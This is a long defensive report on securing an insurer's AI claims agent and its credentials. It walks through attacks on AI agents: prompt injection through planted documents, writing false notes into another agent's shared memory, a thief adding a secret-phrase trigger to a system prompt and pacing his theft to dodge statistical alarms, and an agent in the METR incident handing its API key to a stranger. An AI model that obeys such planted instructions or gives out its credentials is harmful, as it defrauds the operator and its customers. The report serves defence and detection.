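Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, takes a similar view of how much AI mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the new element was the victim's AI, because the attackers used Binance's own tool. The other steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he said that "none of it required a model."

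Segal's list matches what Binance has disclosed. The attackers could still have used an AI model to write the recruiter's messages or the malware, but they didn't need one. Segal was commenting from outside the investigation, and he sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. However, his claim that there is no reliable way to recognise a fake interview goes against his commercial interest.

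Segal also suggests that such a path might stay open for weeks because an employee who suspects that a job interviewer has infected his computer can't report it without telling his employer that he was looking for another job. Segal has no information that anyone at Binance stayed silent for this reason. But Engineer B downloaded the assignment during a recruitment approach that began in September, and the attackers were still using his computer on 20 October.

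The insurer can use this case to test its map. It should ask what a thief could do with the employees' own AI assistant from one infected laptop. If the assistant can open files on other people's computers or send them messages they trust, the insurer needs to show those connections on its map, even if the assistant has nothing to do with claims.

### Shared memory and broad default roles

AI agents inside one organisation can also have access to each other that nobody meant to grant. Amazon's AgentCore offered developers a starter toolkit that set up an agent, including its service role. Unit 42 found that the default role's permissions covered resources across the whole AWS account instead of only the new agent's own.

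A thief who controlled one agent could therefore use its role against the others. He could download another agent's packaged code, search it for the identifier of that agent's memory, and use the identifier to read the memory and add to it. Unit 42 named the result "Agent God Mode". It demonstrated what the defaults allowed but did not measure how many companies left them in place. AWS has since warned that the default roles are meant for development and testing.

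Suppose the insurer has used such a toolkit to build two more agents. One handles travel claims, and the other answers employees' questions about holidays and expenses. If every agent's role covers every agent's memory, n agents have

n(n − 1)

arrows between them. Three agents have 6, and ten would have 90. If each role covered only its own agent's memory, there would be none.

Most rankings would put the holiday agent last because it decides nothing that matters to a customer, but with a default role it can write to the memory that the claims agent consults. A thief might not need a credential, since he could take over the holiday agent by prompt injection, using a document with planted instructions. He could then have it save a note for the claims agent saying, perhaps, that a certain customer's cover includes accidental damage. When that customer next claims for a cracked phone, the claims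 agent reads the note as its own record of an earlier case.

This attack is more limited than an edit to the system prompt, since a note may affect only one customer and the payment limit still applies. It also depends on the agent giving the note more weight than the policy documents. Unit 42's finding establishes that the thief could add the note, but not how often the agent would act on it.

Narrower roles would remove the arrows that the toolkit created, but not those that a company creates on purpose. The insurer might have its travel and phone agents share one memory so that a customer who reports a theft abroad doesn't have to explain it twice. Both agents would then need permission to write to that memory. Anyone who gained control of the travel agent could leave notes there for the phone agent, even if every role were only as wide as the insurer intended.

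The insurer should therefore rank each agent's service role by everything the role can write to, regardless of the agent's purpose. Until somebody replaces the default roles, the holiday agent's role should rank third, alongside the claims agent's role.

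## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

The easiest defence is to cancel credentials that nobody needs. The insurer has already found two: the cloud key in the developer's setup note and the copy of the connector token in the handover document. Most organisations would find more. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that agent developers still handle secrets without standard practices. Ganesan cites a count of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked.

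A program that runs once a quarter may depend on a key and leave no recent trace in the logs, so the insurer could disable a doubtful key for a few months before deleting it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each connection's owner, scopes, expiry date and method of replacement, which would save the next person from searching for these details. But the insurer can't cancel every credential that a thief might want, because whatever updates the policy documents needs one.

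The next step is to narrow the scope of the credentials that remain. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a method in which a program starts with a token for low-risk reading. When the program first attempts something more powerful, the server refuses and specifies the required scope, and the program requests a new token. This can mean more consent screens, so the guidance allows servers to ask for related permissions together. The program may still request too much access if the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, because it then requests every scope the server lists by default, and some developers list every scope the server supports.

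*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which an agent receives authority for one proposed action at a time, after the user, the policy and the request are checked. The agent still needs a credential to request that authority, but the credential should prove only which software is running. One obstacle, according to the paper, is that services have no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing the purpose a person approved, so a payment server can enforce "up to $500" much more easily than "only for valid phone claims".

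Narrowing a credential's scope can't remove a dangerous permission that the software needs. If the insurer issued a separate connector token for each type of policy, a thief with the phone token could still rewrite the phone policy. If phone claims made up a quarter of the total, he would influence 300 automatic decisions a day instead of 1,200.

### Separating usage from configuration access

The insurer's developers use one role to test the agent, read its logs and change its live instructions. They test every day but might change the live instructions only twice a month. The insurer could create an everyday role for sending test claims and editing drafts, and a separate publishing role for changing the live instructions. If ten developers hold the present role and only two need to publish, someone who stole the credentials of one of the other eight could no longer directly change how the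 agent handles all 2,000 daily claims.

The drawback is that nobody can publish a fix if something breaks at night and neither publisher is available. A third publisher would help, but would also give thieves another account to steal. The split offers no protection if an everyday account can switch to the publishing role without a new login check, or if a publisher releases a draft without noticing what a thief has added to it.

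### Shorter lifetimes

Suppose the insurer replaces a key every 90 days and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any time in that period. On average, a stolen key has 45 days left before it is replaced. The agent decides 1,200 claims a day on its own, or 50 an hour if they arrive evenly around the clock.

| Credential's lifetime | Average time left when stolen | Automatic decisions in that time |
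|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 45 × 1,200 = 54,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 × 50 = 600 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.5 × 50 = 25 |

A short lifetime helps even more against a thief who finds an old copy in a backup or a log, since a one-hour token from last month no longer works. But the agent's software has to keep obtaining new tokens, and the agent will stop if the authorisation server is down for more than an hour.

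The thief may also steal a refresh token, which the software uses to get new access tokens. For applications that cannot store a secret securely, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to rotate refresh tokens, issuing a new one and cancelling the old one at each use. If the thief and the application both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails, which can alert the server to the theft.

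The figure of 25 counts the decisions the agent makes while the stolen token works. It is a fair measure of exposure for the agent's service role, which a thief must keep using to order payments, but a poor one for the developer role, which a thief needs for only a minute to add a sentence to the prompt. Over the next half hour, that sentence affects 2% of 25 claims, so the insurer loses $90 on average before the token expires. The prompt stays changed after that, so a loss that goes unnoticed until day 40 still reaches $172,800, the same as with a 90-day key.

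### Why a copied DPoP token fails

Anyone who copies a short-lived bearer token can use it until it expires. A service can guard against this by accepting the token only from certain network addresses, which Winterford and colleagues say Okta's product can do. This blocks a thief connecting from any other address, but not one who has already entered the company's network.

A stronger method ties the token to a cryptographic key. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines the OAuth standard for this, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). DPoP uses a key pair, in which a private key makes signatures and a public key lets anyone check them.

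Suppose the insurer's document-updating software uses DPoP. The software creates a key pair and keeps the private key in a chip that won't release it. When it requests an access token, it signs the request, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the original does.)

At ten o'clock the software sends the document server a new version of the phone policy, along with the token and a freshly signed proof. The proof contains the public key, the type of request, the address of the phone policy, the time, an identifier unique to this proof and a hash of the token. The server checks the signature, then checks that the address, request type and token hash match the request and that the proof is recent. Finally, it checks the public key in the proof against the hash inside the token. Everything matches, so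 the server saves the new version.

A thief who copied the token from a log has several options, none of them good.

| What the thief sends with his own text | What the document server does |
|---|---|
| The token alone, as if it were a bearer token | Refuses it, because the token is tied to a key |
| The token and a proof signed with a key pair of his own | Finds a valid signature but the wrong public key, and refuses |
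| The token and a proof that names the software's public key, signed with his own private key | Finds that the signature is false, and refuses |
| The token and a genuine proof he has also copied | Refuses if the proof is too old or was for another address, or if the server remembers its identifier |

The last row is the weakest because the proof covers the document's address but not its text. If the thief captured a fresh proof and the server kept no record of proof identifiers, he could attach a different phone policy to it. The standard depends on the encrypted connection to prevent this capture.

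DPoP needs support from both the authorisation server and the service that receives the token. A service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Keeping track of identifiers is also difficult when several machines handle requests at one address.

The standard doesn't protect against a thief who runs his own code on the computer that holds the private key. He can't extract the key from the chip, but he can have the chip sign whatever he wants. He can also create proofs dated in the future and use them later from another computer, unless the server requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently issued. The Binance attackers worked through employees' own computers, where this kind of protection is weakest.

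### Tokens meant for another service

An agent often reaches a service through an intermediary. The insurer's agent, for example, might call an MCP server that looks up customers by querying the customer database. The protocol's current rules forbid the MCP server from passing along the token it received, even though that is the easiest design. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced these rules as live on 28 July.

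Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a program requesting a token to name the MCP server it intends to use. That server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it, and must not accept or forward any other token. To query a customer database, for example, the MCP server needs a separate token from the database's own authorisation server.

If the insurer's MCP server forwarded tokens, the database's logs could show its requests as coming from somebody else, which would confuse an investigation. A thief who broke into one service could also collect tokens there and use them at every other service that accepted them. Under the rules, a token stolen from the customer-lookup server doesn't work at the payment server.

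A stolen token still works at the customer-lookup server, because MCP continues to use bearer tokens. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and programs that run a server on the same computer should take credentials from their local settings instead. Where the rules apply, they work only if the authorisation server supports tokens restricted to a single destination. Fett and colleagues report that many organisations have found such restrictions too cumbersome, and they consider tying a token to its sender more robust. The insurer should use DPoP where its services support it and require the destination check everywhere else.

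### Keeping secrets in a broker

A broker is a separate program that holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. When the agent requests an action, the broker adds the credential after the request has left the agent's software, so the agent never receives the credential and can't reveal it.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. They gave code in the agent's environment permission to use a GitHub connection, then searched that environment for the credential. The code could log in to GitHub, but the researchers found no credential in its settings, in 12 common storage locations or in the requests it prepared. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result. The researchers did not test redirected requests or a compromised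 destination, and they describe the study as small.

One connection failed because the broker put the key in the request's header, but the economic data service required it in the web address. No secret leaked, but somebody would have had to fix the connection. A broker also puts many secrets in one place, which makes it an attractive target itself.

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. Prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and connections with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. These are the vendor's own judgements, but the pattern is plausible. If the insurer's broker holds the service role, a thief who controls the agent can't copy the role to his own computer, but he can still ask the broker to make payments.

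A broker can refuse some of those requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which a broker beside each agent limits the number, destination and size of its requests. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) go further by replacing general use of a key with a narrow action the agent can request. At the insurer, the action might be "pay this open claim to the account on file", which gives a thief far fewer options than "send a payment".

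### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines several of these defences. It adapts passkeys, which are key pairs that each work for a single website. The private key stays in secure hardware, and the browser determines which site the key may sign for, so an attacker can't trick a user into logging in to a fake site. An agent can't use passkeys on its own because each login requires a gesture from a person.

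In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds a different private key for each service. The software that runs the agent, not the model, tells the authenticator which service the agent has connected to. Planted text may lead the model to visit an attacker's site, but no key exists for that site.

Before the agent can use a key, a named person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions allowed, an expiry date and any actions that need fresh approval. For a routine action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs, and the service issues a short-lived DPoP token. For an action that needs fresh approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's phone, and their approval covers only that action. Each signature also includes a number that must be higher than the last. If it isn't, the service treats the key as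 cloned and cancels it.

The insurer's developer might use such a mandate to let a coding agent draft prompts but not publish them without her approval. A thief who copied all her files would find no key he could use elsewhere.

Nobody has built the full system. Ganesan's evaluation consists of an informal argument and his predictions for five real incidents. He expects the design would have blocked three, including the Shai-Hulud worm, because publishing a package would have needed a person's approval. He expects the other two attacks would have started but done less damage. He chose the incidents and judged the outcomes himself, so the exercise shows that the design addresses known failures but not that it would work.

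Some of the obstacles are practical. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so hostile code may be able to pass itself off as the agent. Someone who sees 30 approval requests a day may stop reading them. A misled agent can still misuse any service its mandate allows.

### When a misled agent uses valid credentials

Li described that last weakness on shared supercomputers. Even a token tied perfectly to its owner's computer doesn't prevent it, because the misled agent is running on that computer.

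Li, Niu and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that checks what an agent does after it has logged in (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). Each agent receives a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and programs its task requires and limits how much data the agent may move. Software on each machine records what the agent opens, runs and connects to, and sends a signed record to a central verifier every second. If the record shows activity outside the profile, the system can slow the job, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

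The researchers planted instructions in shared files, in a temporary folder and in the output of a compromised tool. In a fourth attack, two agents worked together to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, and 50 bytes is enough to hold a password.

| Defence | Attacks detected, of four |
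|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 |
| Filter for data leaving the network | 2 |
| File-access auditing | 2 |
| Strict isolation of the agent | 2 |
| Behaviour analysis of each agent separately | 0 |

The comparison in the table used recorded attacks in a controlled setting, and the same team designed the attacks and the defence. AEGIS caught the compromised tool only by recognising a known pattern of planted instructions, so a thief who worded them differently might have escaped detection. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but even if those actions were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 7%.

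These results are still stronger evidence than Ganesan's predictions, because the researchers ran the system. Ganesan's design would stop a thief from carrying credentials away, while AEGIS limits what an agent can do with credentials it is supposed to have. At the insurer, a profile could prevent the claims agent from opening a developer's files or contacting an unknown server. It would still let the agent approve a false claim for $180, because approving claims is the agent's job.

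### Signing and approving changes

To keep a thief's sentence from taking effect, the insurer has to check the prompt when the agent loads it as well as when somebody logs in to edit it. A signed configuration makes this possible. When a new version is ready, a separate signing service calculates

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the configuration),

where the configuration includes the system prompt, guardrails, workflow rules, tool descriptions and a version number. Before using a configuration, the agent's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the public key. A thief with the developer role can edit the stored prompt but can't sign it, so the software rejects his version and continues with the last valid one. The version number keeps him from restoring an old prompt that has a genuine signature and a known weakness.

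AEGIS similarly ties each signed profile to one job so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile from another job.

Signing suits a prompt that changes twice a month. The insurer could also sign policy documents, but every correction would then have to go through the signing service. Signing would be much less useful for the agent's memory, because a signature on a note would prove only that the agent wrote it, and a misled agent can write a false note. A thief with the build token could also remove the signature check from the agent's software, so the insurer needs to sign its software releases with a key that the build token can't use.

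The signing service should act only after a second employee has approved the change from a separate account. That employee needs to see exactly which words have changed, and the approval should cover the hash of that text so that nobody can alter it afterwards. If a thief had a 10% chance of taking over either account and the two chances were independent, he would get both with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

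The real probability would be higher, because the same phishing message or infected program could reach both people. An administrator who can reset either account can bypass the arrangement alone. The second employee may also approve a plausible sentence without asking why it is there.

The signing service has to enforce the approval, since a rule that employees only promise to follow is easy to break. In May 2025, somebody circumvented xAI's review process for Grok's prompt. An emergency procedure may be necessary, but the insurer can restrict it to restoring an earlier approved version. An employee could then undo a bad prompt at night without being able to write a new one.

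### Payment limits outside the model

Signed prompts don't stop a thief who uses the agent's service role to order payments directly, so the insurer also needs limits in the payment system.

Asking the model to enforce the limits is unreliable. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) gave 15 models eight attack scenarios based on earlier tests of agents. Among the models he could evaluate fully, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. He then placed a gateway between the agents and their tools, on a separate machine that the agents had no credentials to change. The gateway checks who sent the latest request, whether that person may use the tool, and details such as the recipient. None of the attacks succeeded with the gateway in place.

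In a set of simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven payments and other actions that attackers had induced, along with one genuine payment to a new recipient. Seven is a small number, but false alarms like this one are a usual drawback of such rules. Kodathala also found that an agent with its own built-in tools could use them to perform a forbidden action without contacting the gateway. The insurer's payment system should therefore refuse any order that doesn't come through the gateway.

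The insurer could set three limits: a maximum for each payment, a rule that money goes only to an account the customer registered before making the claim, and a cap of $170,000 on each day's automatic payments. On an ordinary day, genuine claims use $151,200 of that cap. If those claims went through first, a thief with the service role could add at most

$170,000 − $151,200 = $18,800.

He could take more by ordering his payments early in the day, but genuine customers would then go unpaid and complain. The rule about accounts would make it hard for him to collect any money unless he already had a customer's account.

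Payments made under the edited prompt would stay within all three limits. The day's total would rise to $155,520, and every payment would be an ordinary amount to a customer with a registered account. A cap low enough to block the extra $4,320 would also block genuine claims on a busy day. The insurer therefore needs signatures to protect the prompt as well as limits on the service role.

### Giving agents their own identities

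The insurer also has to decide whose permissions an agent should use. Its claims agent already has its own identity, the service role. The employees' AI assistant could have one too, or it could act as whichever employee is using it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, favours the user's identity for this second kind of agent. Kenney and colleagues summarise its 2025 guidance as recommending that tools run in the user's context with the minimum scopes. If the insurer's assistant instead had its own permission to read every claim, a new employee could ask it about claims that he isn't allowed to open.

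But an agent that acts fully as its user can do everything the user can, as Winterford and colleagues found with remote MCP servers. Ganesan adds that services can't tell the agent's actions from the person's. An investigator who found a strange edit to the phone policy would not know whether to question the employee or examine the assistant. To lock out the assistant, the insurer might have to lock out the employee too.

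Separate identities solve those problems but create others. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, notes that anyone can copy an agent's software and key, and that the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, issues each agent a new certificate when it starts, so every service can identify the agent calling it. The insurer would then have many more identities to manage, including those of agents it no longer uses.

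The two approaches can work together. OAuth has a method called token exchange, in which a token names both the user and the agent acting for that user. A service can then allow only

the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions,

meaning the actions that appear on both lists. An employee may be able to approve claims and read policy documents, while the assistant may only read. When she uses the assistant, it can read the policies that she can read, and it can't approve anything. The log records both names.

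The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't yet finished a standard for agent identity and authorisation, so an auditor can't point to one that the insurer has failed to meet. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper that was open for comment from February to April. When it announced the paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations identify, authorise and audit their agents, and which standards they use. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned demonstration project. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

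For now, the insurer should give the claims agent's own identity only the permissions it needs and use combined tokens for the employees' assistant. This would limit what a thief could do with either agent's credentials and make the logs easier to interpret.

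## Detecting unauthorised changes to an AI system

Limits reduce what a thief can do with a credential, but the insurer still has to find out whether he has changed anything. It can't rely on its employees to notice, because few people in the experiments could tell from a system's answers that it had been altered. Software can monitor how people and programs use credentials, what changes in the agent's configuration, and what the agent decides.

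### What a valid credential hides

Suppose a thief logs in as one of the insurer's publishers, adds his sentence about phone claims to the system prompt and logs out.

Credential monitoring might catch a login with stolen credentials. AWS logs the actions in a customer's account using a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, each entry identifies the kind of credential behind the request, such as a user's own or a temporary one for a role. Monitoring software compares new entries with old ones and flags unusual ones. AWS describes an attack on a Bedrock customer in which an intruder with a compromised role tried and failed to create a new user, then signed in to the AWS website less than six minutes later without a second login step. Either event would be unusual in a well-run company's log.

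A careful thief leaves fewer signs. If he works from the publisher's own infected laptop during office hours, the log shows only the publisher editing a prompt, which is her job. After he logs out, there is no more activity to flag.

A stolen service role is even harder to spot, because AWS logs the thief's requests under the role's name. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*, a detection rule from the log-search software company Elastic, therefore flags a role that calls a service it doesn't normally use. The rule wouldn't catch a thief who used the insurer's service role only to order payments, because the agent orders payments all day.

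Configuration monitoring looks for the edit itself, so it can detect one made with a valid login. But it misses changes to any part that nobody thought to monitor, and an employee still has to work out whether the insurer wanted the edit. Decision monitoring can in principle reveal a change to any part, even one that nobody thought to monitor. However, it is slow and doesn't cover payments that the thief orders without a decision. The insurer can find those by checking that every payment matches an approved claim.

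### Three weeks of unnoticed use at METR

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). A researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal server rented from AWS. The server was meant to be reachable from the internet only after a Google login. Its application was "vibe-coded" (an AI had written most of the code from plain-language requests) and had a fail-open fault, so when the login check stopped working, the application let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the server stayed open for several days.

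METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for words associated with AI agents. After finding the server, he asked an agent for its API key and got it. He also added his own login key so he could return. Over three weeks, he used the API key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

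That is an average of about $28,600 a day, more than six times what the edited prompt costs the insurer. METR gives three reasons for not noticing. Its staff regularly run very large evaluations and were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that hit those limits. And because METR wasn't paying, it had no budget to exhaust. It also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

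Eventually the staff realised the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, set up monitoring for unusual key use, and extended its logging of database queries and API usage. It has also worked to remove meaningless alerts, which may matter as much as the new monitoring because the staff had learned to ignore real signals after years of false ones.

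The attacker stole computing. METR found no compromise beyond the one key and reports no change to an agent or to an evaluation's results. The attacker could probably have altered the agents on that server, since he had his own login, but a usage dashboard would not have shown the change. Spending alerts wouldn't help the insurer detect its edited prompt either, because the sentence the thief added makes each request only slightly longer and barely changes the bill.

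Outsiders alerted METR to its next problems. In May, somebody warned it that hackers were targeting its systems. Separately, an independent researcher reported a fault in a public tool that could have exposed unpublished results. METR had already taken the tool offline once and put it back without noticing the fault. METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited the fault.

### Elastic's rule for changes to Bedrock agents

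Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation* (2026) is a configuration monitoring rule that searches CloudTrail every five minutes for eight kinds of successful change to an existing agent.

| Event in the log | What somebody has done |
|---|---|
| UpdateAgent | Changed the agent's instructions or settings |
| CreateAgentActionGroup, UpdateAgentActionGroup | Given the agent new tools or changed its existing ones |
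| AssociateAgentCollaborator, UpdateAgentCollaborator | Connected another agent to it or changed the connection |
| CreateAgentAlias, UpdateAgentAlias | Created or redirected the name that applications use to call the agent |
| PrepareAgent | Made a changed configuration ready for use |

Elastic leaves out the creation of new agents, which it considers a weaker sign of an attack.

Most of these events are legitimate, since developers tune prompts and automated systems may update an agent with every release. To limit false alarms, the June 2026 version of the rule raises an alert only if the identity that made the change hasn't made another in the previous seven days.

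This rule would work awkwardly at the insurer. Suppose one publisher updates the live agent twice a month, about two weeks apart. Each update raises a false alarm, and for the next seven days further changes under her identity raise no alert. That leaves 14 days a month without alerts, so a thief who used her credentials on a random day would avoid an alert almost half the time. If she made changes every few days, he would always avoid one.

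Elastic also suggests exempting automated release systems that cause repeated false alarms. A busy team might have to do this, but the insurer would then be exempting its build system, whose token ties for first in its ranking of dangerous credentials. Elastic revised the rule on 1 October 2026. The website detection.fyi, which catalogues detection rules, still lists it as one that looks for new identities or other new values, and labels its level of false alarms "unknown".

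When an alert arrives, an employee has to decide whether the change was legitimate. Following Elastic's guide, she first checks the identity, access key, network address and program used to make it. She then looks for an approved change request and examines the change itself. If the instructions changed, she reads the new text. If a tool changed, she checks who owns the code behind it. If an alias changed, she checks which version it now points to. A PrepareAgent event soon after the change suggests that somebody has made it live. She also checks what else the same identity did around that time.

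Finding a matching request doesn't prove that a change was authorised. Suppose the insurer approves a new paragraph about water damage, and the thief adds his sentence to the draft an hour before the publisher releases it. The log will show the right person making an expected change on the right day. The employee will find the sentence only if she compares the live text with the text the insurer approved. If she needs to ask the publisher about it, she should telephone, because a thief with the publisher's credentials may be reading the publisher's email.

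The rule would miss edits to the insurer's system prompt, which is kept in a shared library. Editing a prompt there creates an UpdatePrompt event, which isn't among the eight events the rule covers. The eight also exclude changes to workflow rules and tool code, so the insurer would have to write its own detection rules for all of these. It would also need new detection rules if it moved to AgentCore, because the AgentCore rules that detection.fyi lists cover stolen or exposed credentials, not altered instructions.

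Elastic's separate rule, *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* (2026), covers the documents that an agent consults. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model look up documents before it answers.) According to the rule's notes, AWS doesn't log the direct addition or deletion of documents unless the customer turns that logging on. The description of the September 2026 version also refers to an identity making such a change for the first time in the past week, but the settings check whether the whole AWS account has made one. If the insurer loads new policy documents every few days, the account will always have made a recent change, so the thief can load a false document without raising an alert.

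### Keeping logs where the thief can't delete them

All these rules depend on logs, which a thief with the right permissions can redirect or delete. A thief using the insurer's developer role can already change the logging settings.

Bedrock also keeps a log, separate from CloudTrail, of the prompts that models receive and the responses they give. An attacker can switch this log off or redirect it to their own storage with a single request. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* rates such a request as high severity, above the medium rating for changes to an agent, because every rule that examines prompts and responses would stop working. The request still appears in CloudTrail, so the insurer can detect it as long as the attacker can't tamper with CloudTrail too.

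Even a key that seems to offer only usage access may be able to do this. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* explains that the standard policy for some Bedrock API keys also permits deleting guardrails and disabling logging. The insurer ranked its model API key last because it assumed the key could change nothing. If it is one of these keys, it should rank much higher.

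The insurer should therefore copy both logs, as AWS writes them, to a separate account that none of the credentials in its ranking can open. That account should accept new entries but prevent anyone, including its own administrators, from altering or deleting old ones for a fixed period. The period needs to be long. If the insurer kept entries for 30 days and discovered the edited prompt 40 days after the edit, it would have lost the record of who made the edit and when, and it needs the date to know which claims to review.

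Missing log entries should also raise an alert. The agent decides about 50 claims an hour, so an hour with no entries almost certainly means logging has stopped. The insurer can test the log's protection against deletion by trying to delete a harmless entry with each of its credentials, and every attempt should fail.

### How long a changed approval rate takes to show

The agent's 840 approvals a day are only an average. If each of the 1,200 claims independently has a 70% chance of approval, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the variation, is

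√(1,200 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 15.9 claims.

The thief's 24 extra approvals a day are therefore a shift of

24 ÷ 15.9 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations.

About one ordinary day in 15 is at least that far above average, so nobody could reasonably suspect tampering after a single day. Over seven days the extra approvals add up to 168. Random variation grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of days, so the standard deviation for the week is 15.9 × √7 ≈ 42 claims, and

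168 ÷ 42 = 4 standard deviations.

Chance alone would produce such a week about once in 30,000 weeks. An alarm set at three standard deviations on each week's total would detect the thief in his first full week about 84% of the time, and would go off falsely about once every 14 years. By the end of that week, he would have cost the insurer $30,240.

The thief can delay detection by being less greedy.

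| False approvals a day | Days until the shift reaches 4 standard deviations | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | $30,240 |
| 12 | 28 | $60,480 |
| 6 | 112 | $120,960 |

Halving the number of false approvals makes detection take four times as long, so the thief ends up with twice as much money.

This calculation also leaves out innocent changes in the approval rate, such as those a holiday season or a new phone with a fragile screen can cause. If these add variation with a standard deviation of 24 claims a day, the combined standard deviation is about 28.8, and the shift takes 23 days instead of seven to reach four standard deviations. If the innocent changes last for months, even a long average may not separate them from the thief's changes.

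Checking smaller groups of claims can help. If 300 of the 1,200 claims are for phones and the usual 70% succeed, the standard deviation of phone approvals is about 7.9 a day, so 24 extra approvals in one day would be three standard deviations above average. The insurer doesn't know in advance which group to check, but it could check 20 groups every day. With an alarm at three standard deviations, it would get about ten false alarms a year, which seems tolerable.

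A thief who understood this could also have the agent refuse 24 valid phone claims a day. The approval rate would then stay at 70%, overall and for phones, and the insurer would have to rely on complaints from the customers whose claims were wrongly refused.

### Comparing the live prompt with its approved copy

Comparing the live agent's prompt with the approved version avoids this uncertainty. The insurer can keep the approved prompt in the same protected account as the logs. Once an hour, a small program with its own read-only credential fetches the live prompt and compares its hash with that of the approved copy. Any added sentence changes the hash and triggers an alert. The thief's change would therefore go undetected for at most an hour, long enough for about one false payment of $180.

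The program has to check the version that the agent loads, which may differ from the latest draft in the library. A thief with the build token could make the agent's software ignore the library, and one with the developer role could restore the genuine prompt just before each check. Bedrock's log of prompts would reveal both attacks because it shows what the model received for each claim. The insurer could compare the standing instructions in every logged request, excluding the claim itself, with the approved copy.

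The same method works for guardrails, workflow rules and policy documents. The program should check both the original documents and the indexed copy that the agent searches. The method doesn't work for the agent's memory, which changes all day and has no approved copy. It also doesn't help if an employee approved the sentence the thief wrote.

### Test claims with known answers

The insurer could also test the agent's answers directly. It might choose 100 old claims for which everyone agrees on the right decision, submit them to the live agent every night under test accounts that can't receive money, and count the mistakes. A model can answer the same claim differently each time, so one extra mistake means little, but the insurer should investigate if the agent normally gets 97 right and one night gets 80.

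Such a test would quickly reveal a change as crude as the one to Grok's prompt. It might also reveal a change to the model itself. The insurer rents the model from a provider, so it can't check for that kind of change by comparing files.

It would miss the thief's sentence. That sentence affects only phone claims that contain his secret phrase, and none of the old claims contains it, so the agent would decide all 100 as before. More test claims wouldn't help. If the thief had instead flipped 24 of the day's 360 refusals at random, or one in 15, a set of 100 claims that the agent should refuse would include at least one affected claim with probability

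1 − (14/15)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

With the secret phrase, the probability is zero, even for 10,000 old claims. A thief who could read the test set could also tell the agent to handle those claims correctly. The insurer should therefore keep the set where the developer role can't open it and make the test accounts look like ordinary customers.

The day's real claims do contain the phrase. Each night, the insurer could run 100 of the claims the agent approved alone through a separate copy of the agent, with the approved prompt and documents and no ability to pay. The thief's 24 claims are among 864 approvals, so a random 100 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time, and the clean copy should refuse it. Some honest claims will also get different answers because the model isn't perfectly consistent, so an employee will have to read the disagreements. If she finds the same odd phrase in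 two of them, she has a good reason to check the prompt.

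## Restoring the system and reviewing its past decisions

Suppose the employee checks the prompt and finds the thief's sentence. It has been live for nine days, and the insurer began its nightly comparison only yesterday. If she simply deleted the sentence, the thief might put it back, the insurer might lose evidence of what he did, and the false payments would remain uncorrected. A safer response has seven steps, taken in order.

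| Step | What the insurer does | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop automatic actions | Holds the agent's payments | False payments continue until it does |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copies the prompt, documents, memory and logs | Later steps overwrite them |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Ends the thief's access | He could otherwise undo the repair |
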